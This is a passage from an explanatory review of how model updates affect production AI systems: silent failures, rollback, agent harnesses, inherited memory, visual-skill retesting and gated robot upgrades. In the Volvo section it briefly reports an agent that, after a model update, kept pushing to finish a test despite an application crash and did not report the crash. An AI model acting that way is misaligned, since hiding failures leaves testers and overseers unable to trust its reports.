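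The team also needs a way to recognize a bad answer. Error messages and broken formats are easy to count, but a fluent wrong answer may go unnoticed until a user complains. *Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026), a catalogue of 150 production incidents, describes a case in which a scheduled job rebuilt a company's search index with a new embedding model while queries still went through the old one. For nine days, the system gave well-written answers based on irrelevant documents.

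The catalogue can't show how often updates cause such failures. Of the 150 incidents, 97 came from public reports on 12 open-source projects and 53 from a few companies. The catalogue includes only incidents with a documented cause that had affected users or triggered an alert, so failures that nobody noticed or explained are missing. It also gives no count of incidents that followed an update. The closest category, with about 16 incidents, covers search indexes that no longer match the rest of the system, but it combines model updates with changes to the data.

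Among the incidents Paul and Nandy collected, silent failures took an average of 4.2 days to detect, compared with 12 minutes for crashes. A 48-hour canary release could therefore end before anyone noticed a silent failure. They report that automatic quality checks between components caught 73% of silent failures. However, they measured this by inserting faults into their own test system, so the rate in real use could be quite different.

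There is little evidence on how well staged release works. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) notes that research on canary releases has mostly concerned ordinary software, and that few studies have formally examined their use for models when the data is also changing. Staged release by design limits how many people see a bad version, but it is unknown how many regressions it catches.

If a new version fails, the team has to restore the old model and everything that changed with it, as with Zalando's rankers and their embeddings. If Tursio had gone back from GPT-4.1 to GPT-4-32k, it would have needed the old prompts too. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* therefore recommends saving each working combination of model, prompts, indexes and other parts, and restoring it as a whole.

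Rollback also requires the old model to still be available. With 60 days' notice of its retirement, a team that needs two months to migrate has no time to run the new version while it can still switch back. If the team can migrate in two weeks, it has about six weeks to find a problem and switch back.

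## Agents whose tools, memory and instructions were built for an earlier model

When Tursio and Verint changed models, they mainly had to rewrite or recheck prompts. An agent, a language model that works through a task by using tools, has more components that may not suit a new model. One is the harness, the program that turns the model's replies into actions. According to *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026), the harness builds each request to the model, runs the tools the model calls, determines which actions need a person's approval, stores the conversation and recovers from failures. Many agents also have skills, which are saved instructions or small programs for one kind of task, and a memory of earlier sessions.

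### How an agent's surroundings come to fit one model

A harness comes to fit a model because engineers patch the failures they see. Weak models send empty replies, repeat the same tool call, or announce work without starting it. Joshi's harness prompts most models again up to twice after an empty reply, and up to three times when a model announces work and then stops. Skills fit a model because engineers tune them on it, and a memory fits because the model wrote most of it.

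These patches can obstruct a model that doesn't have the weakness. Suppose a weak model often replies "I will now update the file" and does nothing, so its builders program the harness to reply with an instruction to do the work now. A stronger model finds two files with the same name and asks which one the user means. If the harness treats this question as another empty announcement, it sends the same instruction, and the model has to guess. Joshi lists this among the failures that builders should test for. Some harnesses also close a connection after about 30 seconds of silence, which can cut off a newer model that reasons for longer before it writes anything.

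Ye, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Zero*, automatically improved a harness on training tasks and compared it with a minimal one on two models of different strength. On AppWorld, a test of tool use across simulated applications, the improved harness raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score from 75.0% to 91.1% but lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's from 96.4% to 94.6%. The scores match counts out of the test's 56 groups of tasks, so DeepSeek, the weaker model, gained nine groups and GPT-5.6 Sol lost one. Losing a single group is no evidence of harm, but the additions that helped DeepSeek did not help GPT-5.6 Sol on this test. In a chemistry test, the improved harness helped both models, adding 25 points for DeepSeek and 16 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

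### A newer model in existing research agents

*AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025) tested agents for scientific work on 11 benchmarks and ran many of the agents with several models. The simplest general agent, ReAct, lets the model reason, use a tool, read the result and repeat. Replacing OpenAI's o3 with the newer GPT-5 raised ReAct's average score from 39.4 to 44.0.

The changes varied widely around the average. GPT-5 gained 24.8 points on SUPER-Expert, which tests whether an agent can get the code from research papers to run, and more than 20 on two other benchmarks. Bragg and colleagues describe the gains on most of the others as 0 to 5 points, but their tables show declines on four of the 11 benchmarks. The largest decline was from 56.8 to 45.9, on a benchmark that tests whether agents can reproduce published analyses. It has only 37 tasks, so the decline could be due to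 chance.

Bragg and colleagues had also built specialized agents, each with a workflow designed for one kind of task. The table compares GPT-5 with the best earlier model they tried in each agent and gives 95% intervals.

| Agent and task | Best earlier model | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Scholar QA, answering questions with citations | 87.7 ± 1.4 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 85.9 ± 1.6 |
| DataVoyager, finding hypotheses in data | 31.1 ± 5.0 (o3) | 29.6 ± 4.9 |
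| Code, running code from papers | 16.3 ± 9.4 (GPT-4.1) | 13.5 ± 9.4 |
| Table Synthesis, comparing papers in a table | 41.6 ± 3.5 (o3) | 42.6 ± 3.5 |

Three of the four agents scored lower with GPT-5, but this is weak evidence that GPT-5 made them worse. The intervals overlap in every row, and the drop for Code amounts to about one task out of 45. The middle column also shows the best of several earlier models, so its scores may be high partly by chance. With Claude Sonnet 4, Scholar QA scored 86.2, almost the same as with GPT-5. The results are better evidence that GPT-5, which helped a general agent, brought no clear benefit to the specialized ones. Scholar QA also cost nearly nine times as much per question with GPT-5 as with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

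A comparison of two general agents gives much stronger evidence of coupling. With GPT-5, ReAct scored 41.1 on SUPER-Expert, while Smolagents Coder, a more customized agent, scored 3.6. On a test of carrying out a whole research project, Smolagents Coder did better, scoring 62.8 to ReAct's 30.0. These gaps are far larger than the margins of error. A team that tried GPT-5 in only one of the agents could have reached opposite conclusions about the model, depending on the task.

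Bragg and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have tuned GPT-5 for workflows like ReAct's, which would make the model less adaptable to other workflows. They didn't test this explanation, and it doesn't fit the research-project result well.

A specialized harness can also suit several models. *MuninAI* (Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti, 2026) describes a harness that answers questions from a research group's own papers. It raised accuracy from 38.7% to 87.4% on 199 questions, and three open models from two developers showed the same pattern. The tests compared each model with and without this harness, so they don't show whether another harness would have suited one of the models better. The software includes the tests, so a group can rerun them after changing any component.

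### What Volvo spends on keeping a harness current

*Build or Adopt?* (Khoee, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that tests the touchscreen software in Volvo's vehicles. A tester writes instructions such as "open the climate control app", and the agent carries them out on the screen. Volvo built its own harness because no capable general-purpose one existed at the time. The paper compares that harness with two general-purpose ones now available, Claude Code and OpenCode, using the same tools and models for all three.

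Volvo's harness runs the model in a fixed loop. The model receives the current screen, updates a checklist and takes exactly one action. The harness then writes a new prompt from a short log of earlier steps. A general-purpose harness keeps the whole conversation and lets the model choose when to look at the screen and what to do next.

On Volvo's own tests, which spell out every step, its fixed loop did as well as the alternatives. With the two models that ran in both setups, it succeeded in 58–61% of runs, against 55–57% for OpenCode. On open-ended tasks in Google Maps, GPT-5.4 succeeded in 53% of runs with the fixed loop and 80% with OpenCode. It made slightly fewer wrong moves in the fixed loop but recovered from them less often. Among runs with at least one wrong move, 24% still succeeded with the fixed loop, against 78% with OpenCode. Khoee and colleagues attribute the difference to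 OpenCode's longer history, which lets the model notice that an action had no effect.

The short log therefore seems to have limited a model that could have used a fuller record well. But Volvo had designed its harness for different applications and step-by-step instructions, so the 27-point gap doesn't measure the effect of a model update alone. The larger benefit of OpenCode also depended on the model, since Volvo's harness reached 73% with Claude Opus 4.6.

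Four developers together spent about half of one full-time post keeping the custom harness current. Part of this work was retuning the loop and prompts for new models, and the team sometimes delayed an upgrade to avoid it. Khoee and colleagues estimate that a general-purpose harness would need only a tenth of a post, to maintain the tools and instructions that remain Volvo's responsibility. But it would use more computing, because it resends the growing conversation to the model at every turn. In Volvo's tests, each task cost 2.6 to 10.7 times as much as in the custom harness with the same model.

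They calculate that the total monthly cost would still be 3% to 66% lower at 60 tests a night. The extra computing would cost the equivalent of 0.06 of a post with the cheapest option and 0.39 with the most expensive, against a saving of 0.4. With the most expensive option, a few more tests each night would cancel the saving. The estimate of a tenth of a post is also uncertain, because testers hadn't yet received the new setup when the study took place.

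Switching harnesses makes Volvo dependent on another company. The vendor can alter the agent's behavior by changing the loop or how the harness shortens long conversations, even if Volvo changes nothing. Such changes in behavior can affect testing. In an interview, one Volvo tester described an agent that, after a model update, kept trying to complete a test even though the application had crashed, when it should have reported the crash. This persistence helps with open-ended tasks, but in a test it can hide the defect the tester is looking for.

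### Inheriting another model's history

Some agents work on a series of related tasks over many sessions. A shopping agent, for example, has to remember what it has bought and how much money is left. If developers change the model between sessions, the new model continues from a history that the old one wrote.

In *New Model, Old Habits* (October 2026), Choi, Hwang and colleagues tested how inheriting another model's history affects a model's performance. They used series of shopping, travel-planning and web-search tasks, and changed the model once in each series, about a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through. They compared the second model's success on the remaining tasks with its success when it had handled every session itself. Weaker models generally did better after inheriting a stronger model's history, and stronger models did worse after inheriting a weaker one's.

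Part of the explanation is that a weaker model makes more mistakes, and its successor inherits the wrong purchases. To account for this, a second analysis used only pairs of runs in which both histories had the same successes and failures in every earlier session. The effects were smaller but went in the same directions. The correlation between the gap in the two models' abilities and the change after the swap was 0.91, compared with 0.93 for all runs. Both correlations are probably somewhat too high, because both quantities are calculated by subtracting the second model's original score, so any error in that score shifts them in the same direction.

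The second model had also picked up habits from the first. Choi and colleagues measured features such as the length of search queries and how often the model mentioned checking its work. If $v_X$ and $v_Y$ are the averages for the first and second models working alone, and $v_{X \to Y}$ is the second model's average after the swap, the shift is

$$\pi = \frac{v_{X \to Y} - v_Y}{v_X - v_Y}$$

Suppose the first model normally writes eight-word queries and the second four-word ones. If the second writes seven-word queries after reading the first model's history, the shift is (7 − 4)/(8 − 4) = 0.75, three-quarters of the way to the first model's habit. In the shopping tasks, a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters normally mentioned the budget and checked its work more often than one with 4 billion. After inheriting the smaller model's history, it did both almost as rarely as the smaller model.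 Inherited habits were weaker in web search, possibly because long documents filled most of the history.

The researchers then tried editing the history when they swapped models, either by deleting the first model's written reasoning or by replacing each session with a summary. The table shows the percentage of the remaining tasks completed, averaged over the three kinds of task.

| First model → second model | Full history | Reasoning deleted | Summary |
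|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 4B → Qwen 27B | 23.7 | 25.3 | 29.9 |
| Qwen 4B → DeepSeek | 38.6 | 38.2 | 43.8 |
| Qwen 27B → Qwen 4B | 28.6 | 12.5 | 14.7 |
| DeepSeek → Qwen 4B | 28.2 | 15.1 | 16.9 |

Both kinds of editing made the second model behave less like the first. Summaries helped a stronger second model, though it still did worse than when it handled every session itself. Editing the history lowered a weaker second model's score by roughly half or a little less. The reasoning may have served as worked examples, or it may have contained facts that the weaker model needed.

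An upgrade normally replaces a weaker model with a stronger one, so these results favor summarizing the old history before the new model reads it. If a team later returns to the old model, it should keep the newer model's sessions in full. Choi and colleagues' method, DASH, follows this rule by summarizing only the weaker model's sessions, and only when the next model is stronger. With repeated swaps, DASH generally did better in shopping and travel planning than passing on the full history or summarizing it regardless of which model wrote it. However, they studied agents that switch models to save money, and the pairs weren't successive versions of one model. Two similar versions would probably have fewer different habits to pass on.

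### Whether to retest a skill after changing the model

An agent that operates desktop software looks at a screenshot and clicks a button or menu. Small targets are easy to miss, so engineers write visual skills that make the model zoom in on part of the screen first. A skill that helps one model might hinder its replacement, which may find the button without help or zoom in on the wrong place.

In November 2026, Zhang, Qian and colleagues tested whether teams need to recheck their skills after a model change, in *Visual Skill Recertification Across Model Changes*. They studied two moves between Claude 5.5 models, from Haiku to Sonnet and from Sonnet to Opus. Their main set had four skills. One zooms in around the model's first guess, another has the model repeatedly choose a quarter of the screen, a third adds a small view of the whole screen, and the fourth compares two candidate regions.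 They also tried a fifth skill, based on a published zooming method.

The skills' effect depended on the benchmark. On ScreenSpot-Pro, which consists mostly of professional applications, every skill helped both Sonnet and Opus, by 10.4 to 17.7 percentage points. On a sample from UI-Vision, which covers open-source applications, the same skills either left accuracy unchanged or lowered it by up to 10.4 points. Without zooming, the models were already right on about 84% of the UI-Vision tasks, compared with about 75% on ScreenSpot-Pro. The researchers had also shrunk every screenshot to a fixed size, which left a typical ScreenSpot-Pro target 8 pixels across, about half the size of a UI-Vision target. This may explain some of the contrast, but they didn't test it.

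Changing the model mattered less. Zhang and colleagues counted a reversal only if a skill helped one model and hurt the other, with 95% intervals that excluded zero for both. They found no reversals in 10 comparisons on applications set aside for the final test, or in 20 on the applications used for making decisions. The skills' effects still changed by up to 6.9 points in the final test. On UI-Vision, the test could miss effects smaller than about 4 to 8 points, depending on the skill, so small reversals may have gone unnoticed.

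A full retest runs every skill again on the new model. Zhang and colleagues also tried a cheaper method, replay, in which the new model looks at the zoomed views the old model chose. Let $\bar{D}$ be the new model's accuracy without the skill, $\bar{F}$ its accuracy when it runs the whole skill itself, and $\bar{R}$ its accuracy on the old views. Then

$$\underbrace{\bar{F} - \bar{D}}_{\text{value of the skill}} = \underbrace{\bar{R} - \bar{D}}_{\text{replay estimate}} + \underbrace{\bar{F} - \bar{R}}_{\text{error of replay}}$$

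If the new model gets 80% right alone, 86% with the skill and 84% on the old model's views, replay estimates a gain of 4 points when the true gain is 6. Replay's error came mainly from tasks where the old model had zoomed in on the wrong place. On those tasks, the new model was right at most 9% of the time with the old model's views, but 21% to 45% of the time when it chose its own.

The researchers used each method to choose which of the four main skills to keep, then scored the choices on the applications they had set aside. The table shows average accuracy when the agent uses the skills it kept and clicks directly in place of those it dropped. The last row shows the highest average accuracy any choice could have achieved.

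| Choice of skills | UI-Vision, Haiku → Sonnet | UI-Vision, Sonnet → Opus | ScreenSpot-Pro, Haiku → Sonnet | ScreenSpot-Pro, Sonnet → Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop all | 83.3 | 84.0 | 74.0 | 76.0 |
| Keep all | 76.0 | 81.6 | 85.9 | 90.6 |
| Same choice as for the old model | 83.3 | 81.8 | 85.9 | 90.6 |
| Replay | 83.3 | 83.3 | 85.9 | 90.6 |
| Full retest | 79.3 | 83.2 | 85.9 | 90.6 |
| Best possible | 83.3 | 84.0 | 85.9 | 90.6 |

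Carrying over the old choice needed no new tests and matched the best possible result in three of the four cases. In the first column it beat the full retest by 4 points. The retest, which used 96 tasks from 12 applications, kept one skill with an estimated gain of 1 point, or a single task, and another with an estimated gain of zero. On new applications, these two skills lowered Sonnet's accuracy by 5.6 and 10.4 points. A small retest can therefore replace a good decision with a worse one. The old choice did worse than a retest only in the move from Sonnet to Opus on UI-Vision, where it kept half the skills and they lowered accuracy.

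Replay did at least as well as the full retest in all four cases, using about half as many requests. Adding a sample of fresh runs to correct its errors didn't improve the choices. But Zhang and colleagues made many of these comparisons after seeing the results, and they don't recommend replay as a general rule. In the second column, it did well partly by chance, because it underestimated the skills on a benchmark where they did harm.

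The study covers only one provider, one harness and two moves to a larger model of the same generation. It didn't test a new version of the same model, a move to a smaller model or a change of provider. Most importantly, no skill's effect clearly reversed, which is the problem retesting is meant to catch. The old choice did well, which shows that retesting gains little when the right choice hasn't changed, but a team can't know beforehand whether it has. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which skills helped with some models and harnesses and hurt with others. For the changes they studied, moving a skill to a different kind of software was riskier than moving it to a different model.

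### Checking a robot's new component before it takes over

A bad click is usually easy to undo, but a robot can drop an object or hit someone. *Governed Capability Evolution* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) proposes four checks for new versions of a robot's abilities, such as grasping or placing an object. The interface check confirms that the rest of the system can still call the new version. The policy check looks for permissions that the existing safety rules don't cover. The behavior check runs the new version and looks for changes such as more retries or longer delays. The recovery check confirms that the robot can still stop safely and return to the old version.

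A new version first runs in a sandbox, an isolated test environment. It then runs in shadow mode, without controlling the robot. After it takes control, software monitors it and can restore the previous version.

In a simulation of a robot arm, installing every new version immediately gave a task success rate of 72.9%, but by the last round 60% of activations were unsafe. With the checks, the success rate was 5.5 points lower, at 67.4%, but no unsafe version became active. Shadow mode revealed 40% of the regressions, none of which the sandbox had caught.

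The zero is less impressive than it sounds because the researchers created the faulty versions, with two faults of each kind that the four checks look for. A real update could fail in a way that none of the checks covers. The high rate of unsafe activations also reflects the design, since eight of the 14 candidate versions for each ability were faulty. The paper reports 15 random seeds and 6 rounds of upgrades in one place, but 5 seeds and 8 rounds in another.

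Returning to the old version worked in 79.8% of the cases where a new version went wrong after activation. In the other 20.2%, the robot would have needed another way to stop safely.
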